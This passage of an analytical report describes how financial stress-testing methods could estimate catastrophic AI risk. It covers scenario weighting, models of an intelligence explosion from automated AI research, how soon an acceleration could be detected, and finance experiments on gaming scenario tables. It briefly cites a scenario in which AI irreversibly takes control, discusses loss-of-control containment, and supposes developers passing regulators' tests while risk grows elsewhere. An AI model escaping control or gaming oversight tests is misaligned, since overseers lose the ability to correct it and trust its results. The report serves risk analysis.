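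When bank supervisors ran their first regulatory stress tests in early 2009, they could base the adverse scenario on hardships the economy was already facing, as Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* recounts. The AI expert has less evidence to draw on and has to supply both the mechanism and its strength. The result depends heavily on the strength. Second-year growth of 4 doublings would give a 12 percent chance of harm, and growth of 6 would give 88 percent.

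The scenario's severity is partly a policy choice. Til Schuermann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), says that a scenario's severity reflects a risk appetite, and that supervisors who want less risk should test against a more severe scenario.

### Conditioning the simulator and computing the harm

The simplest method consistent with the expert's account is to raise the second year's average to 5 and run the simulator again. The average two-year total is then $3 + 5 = 8$, which equals the threshold, so half the paths exceed it and the chance of harm is 50 percent.

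Two other methods from the previous section would change the scenario's timing. A bridge from 0 to 8 puts the average path at 4 doublings after one year, where the expert said 3. Tilting the two-year total to 8 does the same, because it spreads the extra growth evenly over both years. Tilting second-year growth directly would keep the timing right, but only about 4 in 10,000 historical paths have second-year growth above 5. The formula for effective sample size would give a value below one for the 10,000 reweighted paths.

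The analyst might next want the probability of exceeding 10 doublings, where the damage could be far worse. The expert gave no information about this, so the answer comes from whatever spread the analyst chooses for the scenario.

| Treatment of the scenario | Standard deviation after two years | Chance of passing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every path pinned at 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Historical spread in both years | 0.85 | 0.9% |
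| Second-year spread doubled to 1.2 | 1.34 | 6.8% |

In the last row, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 1.2^2} = 1.34$, so 10 doublings is 1.49 standard deviations above the average. All three treatments match the expert's central number, so someone who saw only that number could not tell them apart.

The wider spread is reasonable. Suppose the expert is about two-thirds confident that automated research would raise average second-year growth to between 4 and 6 doublings. This implies a standard deviation of about 1 for the strength of the mechanism, which combines with the ordinary variation of 0.6 to give roughly 1.2. Keeping the historical spread would in effect treat the expert as certain about the mechanism's strength.

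#### Weighting the scenario

The 50 percent applies only if the scenario happens. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance, and growth otherwise follows the historical fit:

$$0.10 \times 50\% + 0.90 \times 0.92\% = 5.0\% + 0.83\% \approx 5.8\%$$

The scenario weight is a probability here because the example has exactly two cases, one with the acceleration and one without. The next table varies this weight and uses the doubled spread to calculate the chance of passing 10.

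| Scenario weight | Chance of passing 8 | Chance of passing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | about 1 in 800,000 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 0.34% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 0.68% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 3.4% |

Each percentage point of weight on the scenario adds about half a percentage point to the chance of harm. Nearly all of the probability of the worse outcome comes from the scenario, so doubling the weight roughly doubles that probability.

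Historical frequencies cannot determine whether the weight should be 5 or 20 percent. Carpenter and colleagues propose a process that would at least keep the scenario's writers from choosing it. An agency writes a detailed narrative, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability of the scenario and the losses it would cause, updating the estimates as real events occur. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the narrative, and starts again with a new one. Keeping the two groups independent seems worthwhile, although the underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes to consult either.

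### Searching backwards

For the reverse search, the analyst can define failure as a 50 percent probability of harm and look for other ways to reach that probability. The search below assumes that growth accumulates evenly within each year.

| Route to a 50 percent chance of harm | Second-year growth | Safeguards | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | 5 | On time | 8 |
| Late safeguards | 3 | Eight months late | 8 |
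| Harm possible at lower capability | 3 | On time | 6 |
| Somewhat faster growth and a short delay | 4, then the same rate | Three months late | 8 |

The last route combines two fairly ordinary problems. Second-year growth of 4 doublings gives a 12 percent chance of harm on its own, and a three-month delay to the safeguards gives 8 percent. Together they make harm as likely as it is in the expert's scenario. A full year's delay would give an 83 percent chance of harm even without acceleration. An expert on AI progress might not have mentioned the safeguards' schedule.

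The historical probabilities are a poor guide to which growth path to worry about. Under the base simulator, 4 doublings in each of the two years is about 16 times as likely as 3 in the first and 5 in the second. A search for the most likely route to 8 doublings would therefore return a steady rise and miss the abrupt change that the expert had in mind.

The search found the safeguards' schedule only because the model already contained a date for them. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and co-authors that traces pathways forwards from an AI system's characteristics and backwards from the kinds of harm society could suffer. Tracing these pathways before building the simulator would help the analyst decide which variables to include.

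### Reporting the assumptions

*Admissibility Alignment* calls for confidence intervals around simulated risk estimates. With 10,000 paths, the 95 percent interval around the historical figure would run from about 0.7 to 1.1 percent. This interval covers only the error from running a limited number of paths. Changing the historical fit, as shown in the earlier table, produced figures from 0.08 to 4.8 percent, so reporting the narrow interval alone would mislead readers.

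A useful report on this example would give the period and capability measure used for the fit, the assumed threshold and safeguard date, the strength of the mechanism, and who chose the spread. It would also state the conditional result separately from the weighted one, for example, "If automated research raises second-year growth to 5 doublings, the chance of harm is 50 percent. With a 5 to 20 percent chance of that happening, the overall chance is between 3 and 11 percent." Readers who disagree with the weight could then substitute their own.

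### What could replace a bank's capital

A bank's stress test ends by comparing its remaining capital, the equity funding that absorbs losses, with a required level. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that AI agents have no equivalent of capital, for three reasons. Their harms share no common unit. Their protections are not interchangeable, because spare capacity for human review can't be used to reverse a payment. Finally, although a bank can make up lost money later, some harms from AI agents are irreversible, such as the theft of a dataset.

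Nagaraj and Lee prove that no budget for detection and reversal can bring irreversible harm within an acceptable limit, which leaves only prevention. Their result depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. In the doublings example, people could still act on a warning before capability reached the threshold. Three measures might show how able they are to do so.

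**Margin before the threshold.** In the historical forecast, capability is 2 doublings short of the threshold when the safeguards arrive. In the expert's scenario, the average margin is zero. The margin is easy to calculate, but it doesn't account for speed.

**Time to respond.** Suppose monitors confirm the acceleration three months into the second year, when capability has reached 4.25 doublings and the remaining margin is 3.75. That margin lasts nine months at 5 doublings a year, compared with fifteen months at 3 a year. If emergency measures take a year to put in place, they would be ready in time only at the slower rate.

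*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model where two rival countries pause AI development. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, because computing power kept growing while the capability gap stayed the same. Under the example's assumed costs and benefits, the agreement stops being worth keeping in the nineteenth month, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months.

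Time to respond is useful only if decision makers are willing to act. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that measures to contain an AI system can do serious harm. Decision makers are more likely to take these measures if society can withstand the effects, so that resilience also matters.

**Safeguard capacity.** If developers in the example could finish the safeguards three months early, the chance of harm in the expert's scenario would fall from 50 percent to about 6 percent. With the doubled spread, it would fall only to about 15 percent, so an analyst who understates the spread will overstate how much the extra capacity reduces the risk.

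Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats capacity as the rate at which safety research reduces danger. In its numerical scenario, the most advanced model starts out 57 times as dangerous as a proposed limit allows, so researchers have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months at best, so reaching the limit takes at least about 17 of the 30 months before the deadline. The plan can therefore work only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity.

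Capacity is also easy to overcount. Three independent checks that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand, but if all three rely on the same AI model and share its blind spots, they could still miss one in ten. Nagaraj and Lee derive the general result that adding agents built on a shared model never removes the risk they have in common.

The time available to respond, minus the time a response would take, is probably the closest substitute for a capital ratio. It has a natural unit and a clear pass mark of zero, and better safeguards and a larger margin both improve it. It would not help against a harm that arrives without warning, and there is no standard way to measure it yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build societal resilience to AI uneven and largely untested. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025)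 suggests first defining resilience to a particular forecast shock, then identifying the capacities it depends on, and then designing a measurement.

### How close published work comes

As of December 2026, no published study appears to carry out the whole procedure for a catastrophic AI risk. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, find that the field has few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic scenarios and no consensus on the state of the art.

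Gan's work on risk ceilings comes closest to a worked stress test of a catastrophic AI scenario. It starts from a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost all cognitive tasks in 18 months. Proceeding at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control, and regulation based on independent risk assessments reduces that chance to around 40 percent. The AI Futures Project offers these figures "for the sake of example".

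Gan fits a model of computing power, capability and safety research to these judgements, then uses it to compare policies. Under one policy, a developer spends a year on safety research alone before resuming development, and puts all its spare computing power into safety research from then on. The risk falls to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as in the fitted model, and to 8 percent if it is only 69 percent as productive.

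This covers the harm, its drivers, an expert scenario and a resulting probability. But the 75 percent is an input, and at a given level of productivity each policy produces a single path for capability rather than a spread of paths within the scenario. The analysis also has no simulator fitted to past AI progress that could be conditioned on the scenario.

Other work supplies some of what is missing. *Admissibility Alignment* has a scenario generator, repeated simulation and measures of tail risk, but applies them to an AI system's decisions rather than to a catastrophe for society. Carpenter and colleagues formally propose a way to produce narratives and estimate their probabilities, but do not complete an application of it. A first full study could build on Gan's model by drawing growth and the productivity of safety research at random. It would fit growth to past data and then impose the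 expert scenario.

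## What past AI progress can reveal about acceleration

The base simulator in the worked example drew every year's growth from the same distribution, so any acceleration had to come from the expert. Other simulators fitted to past trends in AI have the same limitation. But past growth rates still bear on whether automated research would speed up or slow down, and new data might show an acceleration soon after it starts.

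### The data that simulators use

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) bring together the main data series on AI progress. Some series measure the computing power that developers use to train AI systems. Others measure algorithmic efficiency, which improves when a system needs less computing power to reach the same performance. The time-horizon figures, from METR's January 2026 release, measure the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

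| Series | Rate of change (with reported intervals) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | Grows 1.5-fold a year | Six decades |
| Spending on computing hardware for AI | Grows 2.5-fold a year | Last decade |
| Computing power in the largest training runs | Grows 4-fold a year | Last decade |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | Halves every 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 2012–2023 |
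| Computing power needed to run open models at a fixed standard | Falls 3.2-fold a year (1.5 to 6.8) | April 2024 to November 2025 |
| Time horizon | Doubles every 196 days (162 to 223) | 2019–2025 |
| Time horizon, recent years only | Doubles every 131 days (107 to 161) | Since 2023 |

Genewein and colleagues multiply the growth in hardware, spending and efficiency to get "effective compute", which they estimate grows about tenfold a year. Effective compute measures the inputs to AI. Capability indices try to measure the output by putting scores from many benchmarks on one scale. On one index that Tadepalli cites, better software accounts for 0.30 units of yearly progress and more computing power for 0.27. If AI took over software research, only the software part would speed up directly.

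The most relevant series are also the shortest. The running-cost series covers 19 months, and a modeller who uses the time horizon has to choose which years to include. Extrapolating from the full record gives 3.7 doublings over the next two years, while extrapolating from the period since 2023 gives 5.6, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 3.6.

The time horizon has therefore already accelerated once, but automated research probably wasn't the main reason. The series in the table mostly cover years when people did nearly all the research, with some help from AI tools. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan et al., GovAI, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

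### The feedback equation

Growth economics offers an equation for how automated research might feed back into AI progress. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, take it from the supplementary materials to Chan and co-authors' paper:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software and $E$ is the effective amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. Doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by $2^\lambda$. Doubling software quality divides it by $2^\beta$, because the easiest improvements have already been made.

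While people do the research, $E$ depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it, $E$ rises in proportion to $A$, since better software supplies more research labour from the same computers. The equation then becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \lambda-\beta = \beta(r-1), \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

The constant $c$ sets the initial speed. If the returns parameter $r$ is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. If $r$ is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time, and if it is below 1, each takes longer.

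Chan and co-authors' central values are $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $r$ is about 1.39 and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. Nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Infinitely many doublings would take only 19 months, at which point software quality would be infinite. Li and colleagues call this outcome an explosion. Chan and co-authors treat it as the point where the equation breaks down rather than a prediction.

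The useful feature of $r$ for a modeller is that it can be estimated before any explosion. Suppose that people do the research and that both software quality and labour grow at constant rates. The two effects on the growth rate must then cancel, which requires $\beta$ times the growth of $A$ to equal $\lambda$ times the growth of $E$. Hence

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of software quality}}{\text{growth rate of research labour}}.$$

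If research labour doubled every twelve months and software quality every eight months, $r$ would be 1.5. Historical data showing steady growth can therefore provide information about a future acceleration, as long as the modeller supplies the equation. A simulator that only extends the trend in $A$ does not use this information.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

Li and colleagues cite a 90 percent interval for $r$ of 0.727 to 2.094, taken from a note in Chan and co-authors' paper. To two decimals, it matches an estimate for computer vision in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. The interval therefore seems to describe progress in image recognition, although the systems that now do AI research are mainly language models.

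Tadepalli compares this estimate with others, including one from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). The intervals for these estimates do not all use the same confidence level.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
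| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and co-authors |
| Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

The result depends heavily on the field. The language-model interval lies entirely above 1, while most of the chess interval lies below it. The language-model estimate probably deserves extra weight because language models are the closest match to current AI research, but Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions behind the debate as "shakier than most people realize". They argue for experiments that would measure the returns to research directly.

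Even a reliable estimate of $r$ would not determine the speed, because speed depends on $\varepsilon$. Chan and co-authors' $\lambda$ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Tadepalli assumes $\lambda$ is at most 1, since researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If $\lambda$ were 0.7 with the same $r$, $\varepsilon$ would be half as large. With the same initial growth rate, the equation's solution would then reach infinity after about 33 months instead of 17.

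### How lumpy progress widens the range of dates

The equation gives a single date, which is unhelpful for a stress test. Li and colleagues replace its smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each one multiplies capability by a fixed factor, and as capability rises, the next improvement tends to arrive sooner. In this model, an explosion always happens if $r$ is above 1 and never otherwise, regardless of the randomness. But its date now has a distribution, whose width depends on the size of the improvements.

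Li and colleagues use Chan and co-authors' central values and hold the average initial pace at one doubling per 4.5 months. The dates below are in months after AI takes over the research. They say these dates illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

| Effect of each improvement on capability | Average date | 5–95% range | Chance of an explosion within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | Practically zero |
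| Raises it by 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubles it | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Raises it tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Larger improvements delay the average date but make a very early explosion much more likely. Li and colleagues treat the size of a typical improvement as a free parameter because it has no direct counterpart in the data. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, which favours the upper rows. But this evidence comes from past human research, and AI systems doing research might find improvements of a different size.

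The model also gives a rule for how early to act. When each improvement doubles capability, the expected time until the explosion is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5–95 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. The relative uncertainty therefore stays the same as the explosion approaches. To have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time, a response that takes twelve months has to start while capability still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The illustration begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so on its assumptions even a response started on the first day would have less than a 95 percent chance of being ready.

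### How soon data could show an acceleration

Li and colleagues also ask how many improvements an observer must see before recognising an acceleration. They make the test as easy as possible by assuming the observer knows how fast improvements arrived at the start and sees the exact waiting time before each one. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer decides whether the average rate of arrival has stayed the same or has risen by a known proportion with each improvement.

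Let $\ell$ be the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. If each one doubles capability, $\ell$ is $0.39 \times \log 2$, or 0.27, so the rate rises by 31 percent each time. For small $\ell$, the number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

$$n \approx \sqrt[3]{\frac{12z^2}{\ell^2}}$$

where $z$ depends on the acceptable error. It is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the same chance of missing a real acceleration.

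The cube root appears because evidence accumulates slowly at first. After $k$ improvements, the two possibilities differ by $k\ell$ in the logarithm of the arrival rate, and the next waiting time provides evidence roughly in proportion to the square of that difference. Adding these squares over $n$ improvements gives about $\ell^2 n^3/3$. The observer can decide once this total reaches a fixed level, so $n^3$ must grow in proportion to $1/\ell^2$. If $\ell$ were one eighth as large, the observer would need four times as many improvements but could decide after half as much total acceleration on the logarithmic scale.

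The exact results for a 5 percent error are:

| Effect of each improvement on capability | Improvements needed | Speed of progress by then | Expected time left, as a share of the original | Months left (5–95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 130 | 1.7 times the initial speed | 60% | 9.4–10.8 |
| Raises it by 10% | 30 | 3 times | 33% | 4.4–6.9 |
| Doubles it | 9 | 11 times | 9% | 0.9–2.8 |
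| Raises it tenfold | 5 | 89 times | 1% | 0.1–0.6 |

An observer can therefore sometimes detect an acceleration from historical data before it is too late. If progress consists of many small improvements, the observer could recognise the change after about seven months, when speed has risen by only two thirds and most of the time is still left. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine of them to recognise the change, and by then capability has risen 512-fold. If the eight-doubling threshold in the worked example were on this scale, AI would have crossed it before the observer could recognise the acceleration.

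A real observer would not know the initial rate. An approximate, unproven calculation by Li and colleagues suggests that such an observer would need about 1.6 times as many improvements to detect acceleration, or roughly 14 in the doubling case. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough to detect it reliably. The test also assumes that acceleration starts with the first observation, but in practice nobody knows when it will start. An analyst who repeats the test after every new model would need a stricter standard to avoid too many false alarms.

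Outsiders also see finished models, which combine many improvements and so obscure when each one arrived. But they can look at more than the speed of progress. The jump from 1 to 26 percent in Anthropic's figures concerns the cause of a possible acceleration, which may show up before its effects do. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's staff were running AI agents for 3.1 workdays per human workday. Li and colleagues caution that figures like this do not measure effective research labour, partly because computing power grew at the same time. GovAI's paper proposes placing auditors inside the leading companies and requiring the companies to report how much of their research AI carries out and how they allocate research spending. That would give a modeller much better data on $E$, which public benchmarks barely reveal.

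### Why uncertainty about r leads to long waits

The dates so far assume that $r$ is known. If $r$ is only slightly above 1, an explosion is certain in the model but could take a very long time. In the smooth version, the wait is $T = 1/(\varepsilon g)$, where $g$ is the initial growth rate, 0.154 a month in this example. The wait exceeds $t$ months whenever $\varepsilon$ lies between zero and $1/(gt)$. If values of $\varepsilon$ just above zero are all about equally plausible, the probability of a wait longer than $t$ months falls in proportion to $1/t$, so doubling $t$ only halves it.

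With a tail that falls this slowly, the average wait is infinite, even if an explosion is certain to happen eventually. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a lognormal distribution for $r$ that matches the interval of 0.727 to 2.094. It gives a 74 percent chance that $r$ is above 1. If $r$ is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. A modeller should therefore report the median and the chance of an explosion before particular dates, rather than an average date.

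The long tail also makes a period without an explosion weaker evidence against $r$ being above 1. If AI had carried out all AI research for five years without an explosion, that fact alone would lower the probability that $r$ is above 1 from 74 to about 30 percent under Bayes' rule. Growth data from those years would probably be more informative.

Uncertainty about $r$ has an even larger effect on the early dates. With $r$ fixed at 1.39 and improvements of 1 percent, the chance of an explosion within a year is less than one in a trillion. If $r$ instead comes from the lognormal distribution, the chance is about 25 percent, because any value above about 1.54 is high enough to produce an explosion in that time. A scenario that specifies only the central estimate of $r$ would leave out nearly all of this risk.

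### Delays and ceilings

The explosion also depends on AI systems putting each improvement to use immediately. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help with research. Li and colleagues add a delay $D$, so that research labour today depends on the software from $D$ months ago:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA(t)^{1-\beta}\big(kA(t-D)\big)^\lambda$$

With any fixed delay, however short, $A$ stays finite at every date. The research labour in each period of length $D$ comes from software that already exists, so its amount is limited. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly concludes that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time to complete one round of feedback rapidly approaches zero.

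The delay prevents $A$ from becoming infinite, but its growth could still be dangerous. With a three-month delay and $r$ at 1.39, the logarithm of $A$ eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had already improved by 10 doublings would reach 20 doublings about six months later and 40 about six months after that. If a stress test sets a finite threshold for harm, the delay changes when AI crosses it, and it doesn't matter whether $A$ would ever become infinite.

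Computing power could also limit acceleration, because AI researchers need it for experiments. If it does not grow, adding more researchers will help less and less. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a standard economic formula in which even unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, assuming a substitution parameter of −0.2. If the formula gives labour and computing power equal weight, changing the parameter to −1 lowers the limit to twofold. Historical estimates are inconclusive. Tadepalli cites research in which computing power and researchers substitute easily for each other when the data cover all research computing, but not at all when they cover only the largest-scale experiments.

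Even long-running acceleration may not continue. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a similar explosive curve to two thousand years of world population data, and it predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite. Growth had slowed, and the 1960 curve had no term for whatever slowed it.

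### Simulations built from past growth rates

Several growth models use these inputs to estimate probabilities or dates. Davidson and Houlden assume full automation of AI research and estimate a 60 percent chance that software would then advance in one year by more than three years' worth of progress at the recent pace. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the wider economy. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Both results assume a level of automation not found in the historical data.

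Without assuming full automation, Tadepalli models AI research as many tasks that complement one another, so slow progress on one holds back the rest. AI can improve by performing a larger share of the tasks (capability) or by doing more work with the same computers on tasks it already performs (efficiency). An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because the remaining human tasks become a bottleneck if capability lags, and a fixed supply of computing power gets spread across more and more tasks if efficiency does.

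He calculates a separate return for each:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

An explosion occurs if both are above 1. The next table defines the symbols and gives the growth rates in doublings a year.

| Input | Central value | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, $g_\nu$ | 1.33 | 0.61–2.91 | Four published estimates, weighted by judgement |
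| Growth in research staff, $g_R$ | 1.24 | 0.92–1.66 | Mainly staff counts since late 2022; the top adds computing power for experiments and the bottom mirrors it |
| Growth in time horizon, $g_h$ | 2.78 | 2.27–3.40 | METR's measurements since 2023 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software, $s$ | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | A published confidence interval |
| How quickly long tasks become rare, $k$ | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Two sets of timed tasks, with different cut-offs |
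| How easily one task substitutes for another, $\sigma$ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Other growth models and indirect evidence |

The central values give an efficiency return of 1.07 and a capability return of 3.45. Tadepalli then draws 200,000 combinations of inputs. Efficiency passes its test in 56 percent of them and capability in 85 percent. An explosion occurs in the 49 percent of draws where both pass.

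All the growth rates come from a period without an explosion, yet about half the draws produce one. This is strong evidence against the simple claim that historical data obscure extreme outcomes. The explosions come from the assumed feedback between AI and research, since a simulator that only continued the same growth rates would produce none. Tadepalli has an equation for this feedback but no completed example of it.

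The 49 percent is the share of draws that have an explosion when inputs are drawn from ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the variance in the result, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. No explosions occur in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85 percent of draws in the fastest fifth have one. The inputs with the weakest evidence are $\sigma$, which nobody has directly estimated, and $k$, whose main sample has only 15 tasks that take people longer than four hours. Each accounts for only about 2 percent of the variance because capability usually passes its test by a wide margin.

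Tadepalli's efficiency range leaves out the disagreement between its four sources. He gives half the weight to an estimate based on the price of running open models and one sixth to each of three estimates based on training, then sets the width of the distribution by averaging the sources' own margins of error. The lowest estimate, 0.13 doublings a year, lies almost six standard deviations below the centre on a logarithmic scale, so the simulation practically never draws a value that low.

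The results also depend on how the estimates are weighted. Efficiency would pass its test in about 74 percent of draws if the simulation used only the price-based estimate, about 66 percent if it used only the estimate of training efficiency for language models, and about 56 percent if it used only the one for computer vision. If it used only the lowest estimate, efficiency would almost never pass, so there would be almost no explosions.

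Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments require, which could make an explosion look too likely. It could make one look too unlikely by leaving out the possibility that AI becomes better than any human at choosing what to research. The 49 percent includes explosions at any speed. The smaller of the two returns has a median of 0.99, so many of the explosive draws are only slightly above 1, where Li and colleagues' results imply that the wait for an explosion could last decades. For a stress test, it would be more useful to know the share of draws in which AI reaches a dangerous level before a stated date.

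## Experiments where the simulated world is known

Nobody can yet check a growth model of AI research against the acceleration it describes. Finance researchers get around this kind of problem by simulating the world themselves. They specify the true distribution of market moves, or the whole future path of prices, give a risk model only part of that information, and measure how far its output is from the truth. Such a test can reveal flaws in an afternoon that might otherwise take decades of real crises to expose. Almost all of this work concerns markets, although one of the invented futures below involves automation.

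### Portfolios that look safe in a scenario table

Cai and colleagues start with a market small enough to solve exactly. A share index stands at 5,000 and responds to oil prices, interest rates and credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier companies pay). The portfolio contains one sold call option, which lets its buyer purchase the index at 5,250 in a month, so the portfolio loses money when the index rises. The risk manager shocks oil prices and interest rates and, as is standard, leaves credit spreads unchanged.

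If interest rates rise by 0.3 percentage points and oil does not move, the standard table shows a gain of $3, but the true expected result is a loss of $18. In this market, credit spreads tend to narrow when rates rise, which lifts the index and makes the option more expensive. Moving spreads to their conditional mean gives a loss of $15.40. The other $2.60 comes from the remaining uncertainty, because the seller of an option loses more from a rise in the index than it gains from an equal fall. The standard table can also overstate losses. When oil falls by 20 percent and rates by 0.3 points, it shows a loss of about $71, compared with a true expected loss of $30.

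A trader who knows which variables the table leaves out can exploit it. Cai and colleagues test this in a second simulated market, built to resemble S&P 500 options, where four factors drive prices and the risk team monitors two. The trader combines the index with 12 options to bet on a rise in the third factor, while keeping every entry in the risk team's table within $3 of zero. Long positions can total at most $100. In the worst corner of the table, the standard calculation shows a loss of $3, but the true expected loss is $20.47. The researchers also designed a portfolio to be roughly neutral to all four factors. It looks equally safe in the table, but its expected losses never exceed about $6.50.

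A similar problem could arise with AI if developers knew which scenarios a regulator would test. They could pass every test while becoming more exposed to a risk the regulator does not monitor. This could happen even if they acted in good faith, because effort naturally goes into the risks that someone measures.

### Correcting the table

Cai and colleagues propose two methods that replace each single figure with a range. Adaptive conformal scenario analysis relies on the fact that some scenario, usually a mild one, happens every day. The risk manager can look up the range for that scenario and see whether it contained the actual result. After a miss the method widens later ranges, and after a hit it narrows them slightly. If $\alpha$ is the intended miss rate and $\gamma$ the size of each adjustment, the working miss rate changes according to

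$$\tilde\alpha_t = \tilde\alpha_{t-1} + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. Over $T$ days, the share of results inside the ranges differs from the target by at most $(\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}+\gamma)/(T\gamma)$, however poor the underlying model is.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a model that always predicts the same number also satisfies it. Its ranges miss every day until the method widens them to include every possible number, which produces one hit before the misses resume. The guarantee is also an average over scenarios that actually occur, so hits on calm days can offset misses in a crash.

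Kernel scenario analysis is meant to get the range right for each scenario separately. It searches the record for days with a similar shock and similar market conditions, gives the closest ones the most weight, and takes the range from what happened on those days.

In the small market, Cai and colleagues give the risk manager a wrong value for the index's own volatility, 10 percent a year instead of the true 18 percent, and ask for ranges that contain half of all results. Across 25 scenarios, the uncorrected ranges contain 2 to 19 percent of results. With a typical adaptive correction, they contain 25 to 69 percent. With the kernel method, they contain 40 to 53 percent, but this method has an advantage because it uses the true average result in every scenario.

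The trader's portfolio is a harder test. The target is 90 percent, and every method in the table except the true distribution has access only to the two monitored factors.

| Method | Results inside the range | Average width of range |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 90.0% | $15.80 |
| Standard table, widened by its past errors | 91.7% | $1,113.30 |
| Adaptive method with a neural network | 89.9% | $19.30 |
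| Kernel method with a neural network | 92.6% | $20.90 |
| Kernel method centred on the standard table | 87.3% | $19.10 |

Widening the standard table meets the target, but the ranges are too wide to be useful. Both new methods come close to the truth on average, and a risk manager would see from the width of their ranges that this portfolio is riskier than the neutral one.

They do less well in the worst scenario, which matters most. On the one day that Cai and colleagues examine in detail, the kernel method's 90 percent range for that scenario runs from a loss of $13 to a gain of $4.80, while the true expected loss is $20.47. The researchers note that the range is meant to contain the actual result, not the average, so leaving out the average is not necessarily an error. But if results in that scenario vary about as much as they do overall, the range would contain only about 6 percent of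 them. The adaptive method's range, a loss of between $8.60 and $32.10, is much better. The kernel method was centred on the standard table's estimate in this test, and there were probably few similar days with which to correct that estimate.

The kernel method's guarantee does not cover scenarios without close precedents. Even with precedents, the amount of data required grows quickly with the number of variables that define similarity. Under the weaker of two smoothness assumptions, halving the bound on the method's error takes about 64 times as much data with two variables and about four million times as much with ten.

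The adaptive method requires frequent feedback, though not precedents. With a target of 90 percent and a step size of 0.05, its guarantee comes within five percentage points of the target after 380 observations, which would take about a year and a half with daily trading data and 95 years with quarterly data on AI progress.

### Stretching ordinary losses into extreme ones

Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, tries to produce scenarios with losses that do not appear in the record. Large-deviations theory is the branch of probability that studies how rare events happen. Its central result is that when a rare event happens, it almost always happens in the most likely of the possible ways.

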